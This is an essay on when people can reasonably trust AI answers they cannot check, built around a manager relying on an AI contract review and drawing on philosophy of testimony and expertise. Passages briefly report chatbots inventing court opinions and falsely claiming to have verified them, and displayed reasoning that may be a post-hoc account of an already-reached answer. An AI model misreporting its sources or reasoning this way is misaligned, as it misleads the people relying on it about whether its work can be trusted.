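# Epistemic credit: trusting AI answers without the knowledge to check them

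## What epistemic credit is, and why people rely on answers they cannot check

Epistemic credit is the belief a person gives an answer before checking it, or instead of checking it. ("Epistemic" means related to knowledge.) People have long given this credit to answers from doctors, mechanics and reference books, and they now also give it to answers from AI systems. These systems answer questions about law, medicine or engineering for users with no training in those subjects, and employers often hold those users responsible for the result.

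A procurement manager with no legal training has a week to decide whether to sign a forty-page contract from a new supplier. She gives it to an AI system and reads in its two-page review that clause 14 limits the supplier's liability to twelve months' fees, that a court would probably enforce the limit, and that the contract is safe to sign once the supplier removes an automatic renewal. She can check whether clause 14 mentions twelve months' fees, but she cannot tell whether a court would enforce the limit or whether the review left out a clause that would worry a lawyer. If she believes the review anyway, she grants it epistemic credit.

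Suppose she believes it because the headings are neat, the clause numbers are precise and the tone is like a competent solicitor's. Her credit is unearned because it rests on features of the answer, and she has no evidence that the system is reliable on contracts of this kind. Now suppose the company's lawyers had graded 200 of the system's earlier reviews of similar contracts and found 190 of them sound. Credit based on that record is earned, even though she has checked this review no more than before.

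Unearned credit can still go to a correct answer. The manager who goes by the headings may have a good review, while the manager who goes by the track record may have one of the bad ones. In that case, judging the two managers by a single contract would favor the wrong one. The difference shows over many contracts, because bad reviews can have neat headings too, and a manager who goes by headings will not notice when the quality drops.

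### Other uses of "credit"

The phrase "epistemic credit" has no settled use in the sense meant here, and philosophers already use "credit" for other things. In virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the abilities of the knower, John Greco and others hold that knowledge is a true belief for which the knower deserves credit because she reached it through her own competence and not by luck. Jennifer Lackey objected with cases of learning from others. A traveller who asks a stranger the way and gets a correct answer seems to know the way, yet most of the credit belongs to the stranger. Requiring a lot of ability from the traveller would mean that she doesn't know the way, and lowering the requirement enough to include her would also let some lucky guesses count as knowledge.

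Ólafsson (2025), in *Trust, Testimony, and Transmission*, tries to preserve the link between knowledge and credit by requiring less of the hearer. He argues that it is enough for someone in the chain of tellers to have achieved a genuine success of their own, even if it falls short of full knowledge. That debate is about the praise a knower deserves for a belief, while this report uses "epistemic credit" to mean the trust a reader gives an answer, whether or not the answer deserves it.

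Miranda Fricker's work on epistemic injustice, the wrong of giving speakers less credit than they deserve, is closer to epistemic credit because it also concerns credit given by the hearer. *Measuring Epistemic Trust* (2024) is closer too. It defines epistemic trust as the likelihood of accepting a speaker's claim because of beliefs about the speaker's competence or sincerity. Epistemic credit is broader, since the procurement manager may have no beliefs about the AI system, only a good impression of the page.

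The closest concept to unearned credit is "Epistemia", which *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines as the condition in which linguistic plausibility takes the place of evaluation. The paper distinguishes this from automation bias, the tendency to over-trust automated recommendations, arguing that a large language model has no internal means of forming, holding or revising beliefs and so is not the kind of source that could deserve trust. The concept of unearned credit does not require such a strong claim. Sailors rely on tide tables, which have no beliefs, because the predictions have come true. If an AI system is right often enough about supplier contracts, and the manager has evidence of this, the credit she gives it is earned in the same way.

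### Epistemic dependence

The philosopher John Hardwig opens *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) with a list of things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs but not for all of them, because "intellect is too small and life too short." Epistemic dependence means having to rely on others for beliefs whose evidence one cannot assess.

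Suppose person A has evidence for a claim and person B has none, but B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it. Hardwig argued that B then has good reasons to believe the claim too, though of an odd sort. They are reasons to think that A "knows what he's talking about", and the case for the claim itself is no stronger after B learns of A's evidence than it was before. Hardwig granted that some philosophers would still call B's reasons evidence for the claim, but he thought most of his argument holds either way, so long as B's reasons depend on A's.

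B may not have carried out the inquiry, may lack the competence to do so, may be unable to judge A's evidence, and may not even understand it. The first three are true of the procurement manager, and the fourth probably is too wherever the legal reasoning gets technical. Hardwig argued that B's belief can still be rational. Otherwise, a very large share of beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

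Experts also depend on one another. Hardwig described a particle-physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. Getting a second opinion does not make a patient independent of experts either, because a patient who asks other doctors about a cardiologist is still relying on doctors.

Hardwig also required that the chain end with someone who has the evidence. A human lawyer could be that person, because the lawyer has read the contract and knows the cases. With an AI review, it is less clear where the chain ends. Robin K. Hill, a lecturer in computer science writing in Communications of the ACM, considers the idea that the real testifier might be the many people who wrote the text the system learned from. On her account, the user at least learns from a chatbot's response what a lot of people say on a topic, which is useful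 to the extent that those people are coherent and diverse. That may cover the general question of how courts treat liability limits, but none of those people wrote about clause 14 of this contract. The system must apply the general law to that clause, and the manager needs some reason to think that it performs such steps well.

### Two views of testimony

Philosophers call anything one person tells another "testimony", in or out of court. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two classic positions on what a hearer needs to be justified in believing it.

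Reductionists, whose view goes back to David Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to believe testimony. She must have grounds for thinking the testimony reliable that do not ultimately rest on testimony, and she must have no outstanding reason to think the claim false. Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, hold that a hearer has a right to believe what people tell her unless she has a reason for doubt. Under Tyler Burge's acceptance principle, a well-known version of this view, a person is entitled to accept what someone presents to her as true if she understands it and has no stronger reason not to.

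Both positions face awkward cases. If a reductionist asks for evidence that testimony in general is reliable, nobody has time to confirm enough history, medicine and biology in person, and confirming one speaker through another is circular. Asking only for evidence about this speaker on this occasion seems more manageable, but then small children would not be justified in believing their parents, nor a visitor in believing a stranger's directions to her hotel. Critics of non-reductionism object that it permits gullibility. Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook, written in what appears to be English, containing a report that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the report, but also no reason to believe it, and believing it seems irrational.

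The notebook is a fairly good picture of a first encounter with a chatbot. A reductionist would tell the procurement manager to withhold belief until she has grounds for thinking this system reliable on contracts like hers. The acceptance principle seems to let her believe at once, but whether it does depends on why the default exists. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, reconstructs Burge's answer that an intelligible assertion is a sign of a rational source, because meaningful statements presuppose something with beliefs and intentions behind them. Graham accepts the principle but doubts that Burge's argument establishes it. For a language model, the inference from intelligible sentences to a rational source is itself in dispute.

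Burge's entitlement also presupposes that believing what one understands leads reliably to truth in normal conditions. Graham takes these to be, roughly, the conditions in which human beings evolved language and in which each speaker learned it, neither of which involved chatbots. A hearer can keep the entitlement outside normal conditions, but only while she has no reason to think she has left them. The manager knows that she is reading a machine's output, which may be such a reason.

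Some philosophers combine the two views. One proposal requires adults, but not children, to have positive reasons for trusting a speaker. Another requires only weak reasons from the hearer, provided that the speaker is in fact reliable. On the second proposal, the manager could be justified by weak reasons if the system happens to be good at contracts, though she could not tell whether she was justified.

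### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Whichever view is right, evidence about the speaker can change what a hearer can reasonably believe. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) gives the example of someone resting in a parked car with her eyes closed, listening to a person nearby describe the passing traffic. She can reasonably believe the descriptions until she opens her eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

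Goldman asked how a novice could, without becoming an expert, choose between two experts who contradict each other. Hardwig had described a layperson's reliance on experts as blind. Goldman thought this too pessimistic, because a novice who lacks an expert's reasons may still have reasons of her own for thinking that one expert's reasons are better. The alternative would be to settle the disputed question herself, which *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls "extremely unpromising", since the experts have training that she lacks. The procurement manager, for example, could not learn enough contract law from a book in a few evenings to judge clause 14.

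She is worse placed than Goldman's novice because nobody is disagreeing with her adviser. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) contrasts chatbots with search engines, which prompted some comparison by showing users ranked lists, competing viewpoints and sources. A chatbot supplies one synthesis, so she has to seek out a rival opinion herself, for instance by giving the contract to a second AI system. Goldman lists five places to look for evidence.

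Goldman's list begins with the experts' own arguments. He separates exoteric statements, which a novice can verify, from esoteric ones, which she cannot. The claim that clause 14 mentions twelve months' fees is exoteric, so a novice could catch an AI review that misquoted the clause by reading it herself. The claim that a court would enforce the limit is esoteric, and she also cannot judge how strong the reasoning for it is.

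Goldman allows that a novice can judge experts indirectly. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes and the other never manages a reply, the novice may take this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first has greater expertise. The manager could stage such a debate by passing each system's objections to the other. But Goldman also warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor sign of knowledge, since practised debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them too. AI systems can produce fluent replies for either side on request, so she can gather as much of this evidence as she likes, but most of it is weak.

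Agreement from other experts looks more promising, and Goldman uses probability theory to show when it is worth anything. Let H be the claim that the contract is safe, X the event that one system endorses H, and Y the event that a second system does. The weight of the first endorsement depends on how much likelier it is when H is true than when H is false:

P(X | H) / P(X | not H)

The weight of both endorsements together is

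[P(X | H) × P(Y | X and H)] / [P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and not H)]

Suppose the first system endorses 80 per cent of safe contracts and 20 per cent of unsafe ones. Its endorsement has a ratio of 4, so someone who began at even odds that a contract was safe would become 80 per cent confident. If a second system with the same rates, whose errors were independent of the first's, also endorsed the contract, the ratio would rise to 16 and her confidence to about 94 per cent. If the second system instead agreed with the first nine times in ten, whether the first was right or wrong, the ratio would stay at 4 and her confidence at 80 per cent. Goldman calls such a source a "non-discriminating reflector". His examples are a guru's followers and people who repeat a rumour.

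The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice may assume independence until something speaks against it. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in one field so often take their opinions from the same third party. His reply has some force for AI systems whose developers trained them on much of the same text. The manager can easily get a second AI opinion. She cannot easily find out how far the two systems make the same mistakes, and without that she does not know how much their agreement is worth. (Asking the same system again is worse still.)

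Goldman's next source is appraisal by third parties, including degrees and licences. He treats a credential as a kind of advance agreement, in which established experts certify that someone has mastered the methods and facts they think fundamental. The manager can look up published test results for the system and ask whether her company's lawyers have approved it for supplier contracts. The lawyers' approval is probably better evidence than the test results, if they looked at contracts like hers. A licensed lawyer can usually handle related questions that were not on her examinations, but the manager cannot judge whether an AI system's test results carry over in the same way.

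Goldman says evidence of interests and biases is often among the easiest for a novice to obtain. He cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. The manager can find out who sells the AI system and who supplied it in this case. If the review came from a tool on the supplier's own website, she should discount it heavily. Goldman worried more about a bias that runs through a whole field, because an outsider cannot see it and the insiders who might vouch for one another all share it. The manager faces a similar difficulty with the system's training. Developers use human feedback to adjust the quality and tone of the output, many of the details are proprietary, and any resulting slant would not be visible in the text.

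Goldman thinks the last source, past track records, may be the best of the five. The puzzle is that someone who cannot judge today's answer presumably could not have judged yesterday's either. His solution is that a statement can be esoteric (impossible for a layperson to check) at one time and exoteric (possible to check) at another. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a car owner who knows nothing about engines can tell whether a repair worked.

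Contracts can rarely be checked this way. The manager will learn whether a court enforces clause 14 only if the two companies fall out and the dispute reaches a judge. She cannot build a track record from her own experience in a week, and perhaps not in a career. Her company could build one by having lawyers grade a sample of reviews, as in the earlier example. Goldman's argument allows for this because novices who have good grounds for regarding some people as experts can use those experts to assess others.

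So the evidence the manager can collect alone is mostly the weaker kind, and she can get the strongest kind only if someone with legal knowledge has done some work beforehand. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, surveys the strategies people use with more familiar sources of information and likewise concludes that chatbots present a novel challenge. None of this implies that the review is bad. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) draws on the philosopher Edward Craig's account of a good informant, who needs both competence and a sign of it that an inquirer can detect and use. An AI system may be excellent on supplier contracts and still give this manager no such sign, in which case the credit she grants it is unearned even though the system deserves it.

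### Trust, reliance and calibration

Reliance means acting on an answer, whether or not one trusts its source. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the source will be right. They often occur together, but either can occur alone. The manager may sign the contract because the deadline is an hour away, relying on a review she half disbelieves. Or she may fully believe the review but still send the contract to a lawyer because company rules require it.

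Trust between people usually involves more than expecting someone to be right. A lawyer who tells the manager that the contract is safe has committed herself, and the manager can hold her to it. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that chatbot output looks like the kind of statement that creates commitments, but that it is unclear who has taken on the commitment. The manager can rely on the AI system, but it is doubtful that she can trust it in this fuller sense. To ask whether she expects too much of it, we need only the plainer sense of trust, the expectation that it will be right.

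Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a source and how often the source is right. (Goldman's paper also uses the word, but in Philip Kitcher's sense, where a scientist judges a colleague against her own opinions, which a novice doesn't have.) If 95 in 100 of the system's reviews are sound, a well-calibrated manager expects about 5 in 100 to be bad. A manager who expects no bad reviews trusts the system too much, and one who expects half the reviews to be bad trusts it too little and will spend money on lawyers unnecessarily. Her trust has to match the system's reliability on the kind of question at hand, since a system that is right about supplier contracts may be much less reliable on employment law. A person can also be well calibrated by accident, if she trusts anything that looks professional and happens to be using a good system, but then her trust won't change when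 the system gets worse.

Overreliance means acting on wrong answers, and even well-calibrated people can do it. If a manager signs a hundred contracts based on reviews that are sound 95 per cent of the time, she will sign about five on bad advice, even if she expects that many. Calibration can help her decide whether five is too many, but to avoid those five and still sign the other ninety-five, she would have to know which reviews were unsound.

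## When it is reasonable to defer to an AI system

Deferring to a source means accepting its answer over the one you would have reached alone. The case for doing this is mostly arithmetic. Suppose the procurement manager's own guess about whether a contract is safe is right 60 per cent of the time, and the AI system is right 95 per cent of the time. If she always follows the system, she will be right on 95 contracts in 100. Now suppose she follows her own guess in a fifth of the cases where they disagree. If her mistakes are independent of the system's, they will disagree on 41 contracts in 100, and the system will be right on 38 of those. Her overrides will correct fewer than one of the system's errors and replace seven or eight of its right answers with wrong ones, so she will be right on about 88 contracts.

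Philosophers call this the track-record argument. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) traces it to Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski, who made it about human authorities. The argument can work even if the manager can't check any of the system's answers. But she needs grounds for thinking the system is more reliable than she is, and it must actually be more reliable, because deferring to a source that only seems better would make her less accurate.

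### Replacing one's own judgment or adding to it

If the system is so much better than the manager, perhaps she should ignore her own opinion altogether. On this view, called preemptionism, the authority's verdict replaces the user's reasons rather than being added to them. Lange thinks some AI systems could be authorities, meaning that they are in a much better position than the user on some subject and the user correctly recognises this. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) disagrees, arguing that high predictive accuracy does not amount to genuine expertise. The track-record argument uses only the system's accuracy, so it does not depend on who is right.

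Lange nevertheless rejects preemptionism for AI systems. The user may know something the system has not taken into account, and if the system has a good record, she will be tempted to assume that it has. She may also find it hard to tell when a system has become unreliable, because AI systems often don't hesitate or contradict themselves the way human experts do. And a doctor who replaces her own diagnosis with an unexplained one gives up her reasons without getting new ones.

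His alternative is a "total evidence" view, on which the user treats the system's answer as a strong reason and weighs it along with her own. In the example above, a manager who does this correctly still sides with the system. If the odds start even, the system's verdict that a contract is safe counts 19 to 1 in favour and her contrary hunch counts 3 to 2 against, which leaves odds of nearly 13 to 1 that the contract is safe. She should overrule the system only when her own evidence is very strong, such as a signed amendment that deletes clause 14 and was never uploaded.

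So the track-record argument shows that it is a mistake to give one's own hunches too much weight, not that it is a mistake to weigh them at all. But people who try to weigh their hunches may well give them too much weight, and that seems to me the best remaining case for replacing one's own judgment with the AI's.

In practice Lange's rule is close to replacement anyway. The user defers by default, and withholds or reconsiders if:

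- the question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees
- she has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

A user needs some knowledge to apply these exceptions, though less than she would need to judge the answer. Suppose clause 31 puts the contract under another country's law, and the company's lawyers have tested the system only on domestic contracts. The manager should not defer to the system here, but she may read clause 31 without realising it matters. A doctor using a diagnostic system would be more likely to notice the equivalent problem. The manager probably needs somebody to write the exceptions down for her.

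Lange concludes that few current AI systems meet his requirements, which include sustained accuracy, continuing checks on reliability and a way for users to notice exceptions. He thinks narrow medical imaging systems can come close if they have gone through rigorous clinical validation and clinicians have a way to question odd results.

### Reliable but unsafe

Some philosophers object to the track-record argument because they think being right often is not enough. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, accepts that generative AI is very likely to give accurate answers, but argues that people still should not trust it because its answers are not safe. He calls an outcome safe if it could not easily have failed to happen.

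Pritchard's example of something reliable but unsafe is a parachute that opens 99 per cent of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. A true belief can similarly fall short of knowledge. Someone who concludes from the odds alone that her lottery ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but on Pritchard's view she does not know it, since she would have been wrong if a few balls had landed differently. She would know it if she had read the result in a respected newspaper, because such papers take great care to print the right numbers.

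The argument therefore has two premises. The first is that trustworthy sources and knowledge both require safety, and the second is that generative AI could easily be wrong. Pritchard supports the second by pointing to invented facts and non-existent references, and to systems that describe one image accurately but fail on another that looks identical to a human. He thinks these errors reveal "epistemic indifference", a phrase he takes from Johan Fredrikzon, whereas human experts are at least trying to convey the truth when they make mistakes.

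A system that was right 99 per cent of the time about supplier contracts would not refute Pritchard, since he grants that kind of figure from the start. But the figure doesn't show which contracts the system gets wrong. If a trivial rewording could turn any sound review into a bad one, every review is like the flawed parachute. If all the errors concern contracts under foreign law, a review of a domestic contract could not easily have been wrong, and by Pritchard's own standard it might be safe. His evidence concerns generative AI in general, so it does not show which description fits a particular system in a particular field. An expert's good intentions don't guarantee a safe answer either, because a tired lawyer trying to get clause 14 right could still easily get it wrong.

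I also think the parachute example is persuasive partly for the wrong reason. One failure in every hundred jumps is a terrible rate, whether or not the other ninety-nine were close calls. Pritchard says skydivers carry a reserve chute to make failure remote, not because the main chute is unreliable. But the reserve also makes failure much rarer. If each chute failed independently once in 100 jumps, both would fail on the same jump about once in 10,000.

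People often have to act without knowledge. A lottery player may not know that she has lost until she sees the result, but she would be foolish to spend money as if she had won. Pritchard replies that you would be appalled if a friend tore up your ticket after considering only the odds. I agree, but the friend could easily have looked up the result, and the ticket could have been worth a fortune. The example gives us a reason to check when checking is easy and a mistake would be serious, but no reason to ignore a good record when we can't check.

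Pritchard allows that people can gain knowledge by using generative AI if they combine it with independent support. Sources the user can open may provide that support, but only as far as she understands them. If the review links to a court judgment, the manager can confirm that the judgment exists and contains the quoted passage. She still has to take it on trust that a judge would treat clause 14 the same way.

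### The usual ways of judging a source

Magnus asks how someone reading a chatbot's answer could decide whether to believe it. He considers five methods people use to judge unfamiliar websites and finds problems with all of them.

He argues that readers can't rely on a chatbot's authority, because it has a model of what people write but no separate model of the world they write about. They can't rely on its style either, because a person who learns to write like a physicist usually picks up some physics, while a chatbot can pick up the style alone. Checking whether the content is plausible helps a reader reject absurd answers, but it doesn't justify accepting sensible ones, since nothing in the text shows whether it is a guess or a report.

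Readers can also test a source on questions they can already answer. Magnus calls this "calibration", though the word has other uses. The test works on people because it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ended exactly where the reader's did. Magnus tried it on ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023. The chatbot gave a fairly good explanation of the argument from inductive risk, a well-known topic in the philosophy of science. It often made serious mistakes when he then asked about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a related idea whose name appears in only a handful of papers. One answer credited the thesis to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader who knew about inductive risk would have been wrongly reassured by the earlier answer.

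His last method is to compare several sources. This helps little if they are all chatbots, and he asks why anyone who is also checking traditional sources would bother with the chatbot.

Magnus says that this survey is not a decisive proof, because there may be other methods and people can combine them. A measured record in one field is such a method. He anticipates an appeal to statistics, and replies that no single accuracy figure makes sense for chatbots, since developers keep changing them and results vary with the topic and the wording of the question. This is a good argument against a general figure, but a much weaker one against a figure for one version of a system reviewing one type of contract with a standard set of instructions. A record can still go out of date, so the manager should give less weight to the lawyers' grades if the developer has changed the system since the lawyers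 graded its work.

In one of Magnus's most striking cases, a judge fined two lawyers in 2023 for citing court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had tried to verify the opinions by asking ChatGPT, which generated a reply that they appeared in legal databases, though it had no way of consulting those databases. A system that searches a database and links to the judgment would deal with this problem by letting the lawyer open the source. Such a system also gives people a reason to use a chatbot alongside traditional sources, because finding those sources is a large part of the work.

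Magnus ends by adapting a rule from the sociologist Harry Collins that people should not trust chatbots unless they have a reason they can explain clearly. It seems to me that an organization has such a reason if its lawyers have graded 200 of an AI system's reviews and found 190 sound.

### Nobody who can answer for the system

That reason depends on the lawyers, who can explain how they did the grading and take the blame if they did it carelessly. Koskinen (2023) argues in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that science, at least, cannot do without such people. Scientists cannot check most of their colleagues' work. She shares with many philosophers the view that they must therefore trust one another in a moral sense, which includes expecting honesty and care. Only someone who can take responsibility can be trusted in this sense.

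Scientists can normally rely on instruments they don't understand, such as microscopes, because they can trust the people who designed them. Koskinen argues that they cannot rely on AI in the same way. She uses Paul Humphreys's notion of essential opacity: a process is essentially opaque to someone if the kind of being they are makes it impossible for them to know everything relevant about it. Many machine-learning systems are opaque in this way even to their developers, so nobody can take full and informed responsibility for how they work. She mentions a small printed patch, designed by Tom Brown and colleagues, that made image classifiers identify a picture as a toaster almost regardless of what else was in it, for reasons that were not entirely clear.

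Raising the system's accuracy to 99 per cent would not help, because there would still be no responsible person. But it is less clear that the argument rules out relying on the system. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek hold that scientists can justifiably rely on an opaque simulation if they have tested it thoroughly and it has a history of success. Koskinen agrees that this describes scientific practice well, but objects that it accounts for reliance, not trust. I think Koskinen is right, but reliance may be all the manager needs. Pritchard discusses Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist who teaches evolution accurately because it is her job. He says her pupils would feel betrayed if they found out, but that they "can and should rely" on what she teaches them.

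Several philosophers have replied to Koskinen. *Of Opaque Oracles* offers AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein structures, as a counterexample from scientific practice, and argues that relying on an opaque system does not require trust. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) argues that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, and gives up the assumption that such knowledge cannot be strongly opaque. However, laboratories can check a predicted protein structure by experiment, while contract reviews have no comparable record of accuracy until someone grades them.

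*Living with Uncertainty* argues that developers can be responsible for systems whose workings are opaque. Drug companies, for example, are responsible for medicines that work in ways nobody fully understands. The paper also argues that some uncertainty is unavoidable even in research done entirely by humans.

Koskinen's argument is also limited to AI that scientists use to justify a claim. She sees no problem if AI suggests a hypothesis that scientists then justify by other means. In science, she says, the justification has to be public so that others can examine it, regardless of how someone came up with the idea. An AI answer whose sources independently support it could meet that standard once someone competent had read them, which for clause 14 would mean a lawyer.

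### Accurate answers that nobody has evaluated

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* leaves less room for relying on an accurate system. In it, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc argue that epistemia, in which plausibility takes the place of evaluation, "does not depend on error rates". In their view, a language model selects likely continuations of a text and never tests a claim and withdraws it if it fails. The user receives a finished answer with no visible trace of doubt or conflicting evidence, so she does not test it either. They count this as a harm even if the answer is true.

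The argument is designed to apply even to a system that is right 99 per cent of the time. But its conclusion does not fit a manager who relies on the lawyers' record, because the lawyers evaluated a sample of the system's work and she had reason to accept their verdict. If the objection is that she has not gone through the reasons for this particular answer, it applies equally to a patient who takes a cardiologist's word and to the ordinary beliefs on Hardwig's list. The argument is much stronger against unearned credit, where the user never asked whether the system was any good.

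Relying on an AI system may cause problems over time even if the system is accurate. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) argues that reliable answers weaken people's incentive to understand the subject for themselves. If a company stopped employing people who could read contracts, it would eventually have nobody who could check the AI's contract reviews.

Quattrociocchi and his coauthors argue that connecting a model to documents doesn't solve the problem, because it makes the system "more convincing rather than more knowing". They accept that outside mechanisms can constrain what a model produces. That may be what matters to the manager, who wants fewer bad reviews whether or not the system knows anything. Links also let the user do some of the judging that search engines used to leave to her, if she opens them.

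The claim that models cannot evaluate anything is disputable. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent research systems compare findings across several sources and change their plans when the findings conflict. Even if this is only an imitation of evaluation, researchers can measure whether it reduces mistakes.

### What a trustworthy system would have to do

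Marchal and her coauthors, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, propose three conditions for trusting AI systems. They set aside whether the systems have beliefs and base all three conditions on how the systems behave.

**Demonstrable competence.** Before wide deployment, a system should meet an agreed standard in each domain where people will use it. Experts should supervise the tests and try to make the system fail. The system should distinguish established facts from inference, opinion and speculation. Its answers should also stay accurate as the facts change, which tests with a fixed set of questions do not measure.

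The system's claims must be falsifiable, meaning that others could prove them wrong. This requires an audit trail that sets out the evidence, the tools the system used, how it weighed conflicting evidence, and the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. The trail must reflect how the system actually reached its answer. Marchal and colleagues say that the step-by-step reasoning current models display can instead be a plausible explanation constructed for an answer the model had already reached.

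For deference to be reasonable, an AI system should behave in an epistemically virtuous way: it should avoid false statements, be honest about the limits of its knowledge and revise its conclusions when the evidence changes. Current models are reportedly often overconfident and have an inaccurate picture of what they know.

The falsifiability condition could help even a user who doesn't understand the law. Suppose that, according to the review, the liability limit would probably hold unless the supplier had concealed a known defect. The manager cannot assess the legal rule, but she may be able to find out whether the supplier knew of a defect and concealed it.

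*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* gives a different list of conditions: accuracy, epistemic humility, epistemic access and resistance to epistemic injustice. A system resists epistemic injustice if it does not systematically downgrade some people's credibility, language or experience. Access means that the user can, in practice, inspect, interpret and contest the basis of an answer. The two lists can lead to different conclusions about the same answer. A thorough audit trail full of case law would make a review falsifiable, since a lawyer could rebut it, but it would give the manager very little access. Read strictly, the access condition would mean that people who cannot assess the grounds of an answer are never warranted in relying on it. That seems too strict to me, because it would be enough for a colleague to have the access and tell her what he found.

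A system could also meet every condition on both lists without the manager knowing. Marchal and colleagues point out that human experts are credible partly because of institutions such as peer review and penalties for dishonesty, and suggest new credentials and verification procedures for AI. Such measures could give people evidence about a system they can't test themselves.

### When credit is earned

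The arguments above support giving a source epistemic credit when the person relying on it has evidence that it is reliable on this kind of question. Hila similarly argues that a rational person who cannot grasp the grounds for a claim should evaluate the reliability of its source.

The evidence must be about reliability, and its quantity limits how much confidence it supports. If the company's lawyers picked their 200 reviews at random, finding 190 sound suggests a true rate between about 91 and 97 per cent. To support a claim of 99 per cent, they would need about 300 reviews in a row without a mistake. The evidence can come from any of Goldman's five sources, but most will support much less confidence than this.

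The evidence of reliability also has to cover the kind of question being asked. Suppose 20 of the 200 contracts were under foreign law and all ten bad reviews were among them. The overall rate is still 95 per cent, but the system was right about all 180 domestic contracts and only half of the foreign ones. A manager with a foreign contract who quotes the 95 per cent figure has evidence that the system is reliable, but not on her kind of question. There is no general rule for how finely to divide the questions, so the lawyers have to judge which differences between contracts are likely to affect the answers. This is another reason why the manager can't assess the system's reliability alone.

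Finally, she must have the evidence herself. Excellent test results in a developer's private files do not earn her credit if she has never heard of them. She need not have run the tests, since the lawyers' word is enough if she has good reason to accept it. The more lenient view, that weak reasons are enough if the system is in fact reliable, gives her no standard she can apply before she signs.

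Meeting the criterion makes it reasonable to believe the review, but whether to sign also depends on what a mistake would cost. If one review in 20 is bad and signing on a bad review would cost the company £200,000, relying on the system costs an average of £10,000 a contract. A lawyer who charges £2,000 and catches nearly all the bad reviews is well worth hiring. If signing on a bad review would cost only £20,000, the average loss is £1,000, which is less than the lawyer's fee, and the manager would do better to sign without hiring one.

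## How fluent, confident and well-explained answers win belief

Few people who ask an AI system a question have anything like the lawyers' 200 graded reviews to help them decide whether to believe the answer. Often they have only the answer itself. If they can't judge its content, they have to go by how clearly it reads, how confident it sounds, how much it explains and whether it cites anything.

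Judging an answer by how it is written works fairly well when the writer is a person, because it takes knowledge and effort to write a clear page on liability limits, with the technical terms in the right places and a reason for each conclusion. But a chatbot, as Magnus pointed out, can pick up the style without the knowledge, and it writes about as well when the answer is wrong as when it is right. Readers still take the style as a sign of competence, but they can no longer use it to tell good answers from bad ones.

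Goldman's ratio shows roughly how large the mistake can be. Suppose 90 per cent of sound reviews by human writers are polished, and 30 per cent of unsound ones. Sound reviews are then three times as likely to be polished, so a manager who began at even odds should become 75 per cent confident that a polished review is sound. If an AI system polishes 99 per cent of its reviews, sound or not, the ratio is 1 and she should stay at 50 per cent. If she reads the AI review as though a person had written it, her confidence will be 25 percentage points too high.

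### Honest non-signals

Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, calls features like fluency, helpfulness and having no commission to earn "honest non-signals". They are honest because the system really has them, but they are non-signals because the reader can't infer from them what she could infer if a person had them.

Maynard builds on the theory of epistemic vigilance, which Dan Sperber and colleagues put forward in 2010. On this theory, people monitor what others tell them as they take it in, looking for reasons to doubt it, such as hesitation, a hidden motive or a clash with something they already know. If they find none, they provisionally accept it. An AI answer gives a reader without the relevant knowledge few reasons for doubt, so she may accept it by default.

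People are quite good at ignoring claims that anyone could make, such as a company calling its product the best. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) discusses Hugo Mercier's argument that people are hard to deceive, and accepts it for human speakers, because people who speak confidently risk their reputations and lose credibility over time if they are wrong. Maynard thinks readers don't apply the usual skepticism to AI answers because nobody can see how little effort went into them. The text looks like hours of skilled work. It also lacks the visible self-interest that makes people wary of a salesman, and it addresses the reader's own question, which in a person would be a sign of care.

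*Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026), which studied how well people can tell who or what wrote health advice, calls such cues dishonest because they indicate human qualities that the system doesn't have. This differs from Maynard mostly in wording, since both hold that the cue is present without the quality behind it. The study draws on Judith Donath's view that a signal becomes unreliable when it is sometimes honest and sometimes not, and warns that AI text could devalue the same cues in human writing. The manager can infer less than before from a solicitor's well-drafted letter if a trainee could have generated it in a minute.

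"Non-signal" may be slightly too strong, because clumsy prose might still help someone tell a very poor system from a good one. But that only helps in choosing between systems, and the manager wants to know whether this review is bad.

### Ease of reading

Ease of reading also affects belief apart from anything it suggests about the writer. Psychologists call this ease "processing fluency". *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) summarises their finding that people use ease of processing as a rule of thumb for judging truth. In a 1999 study it cites, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz found that people were more likely to judge a statement true if its print stood out clearly from the background.

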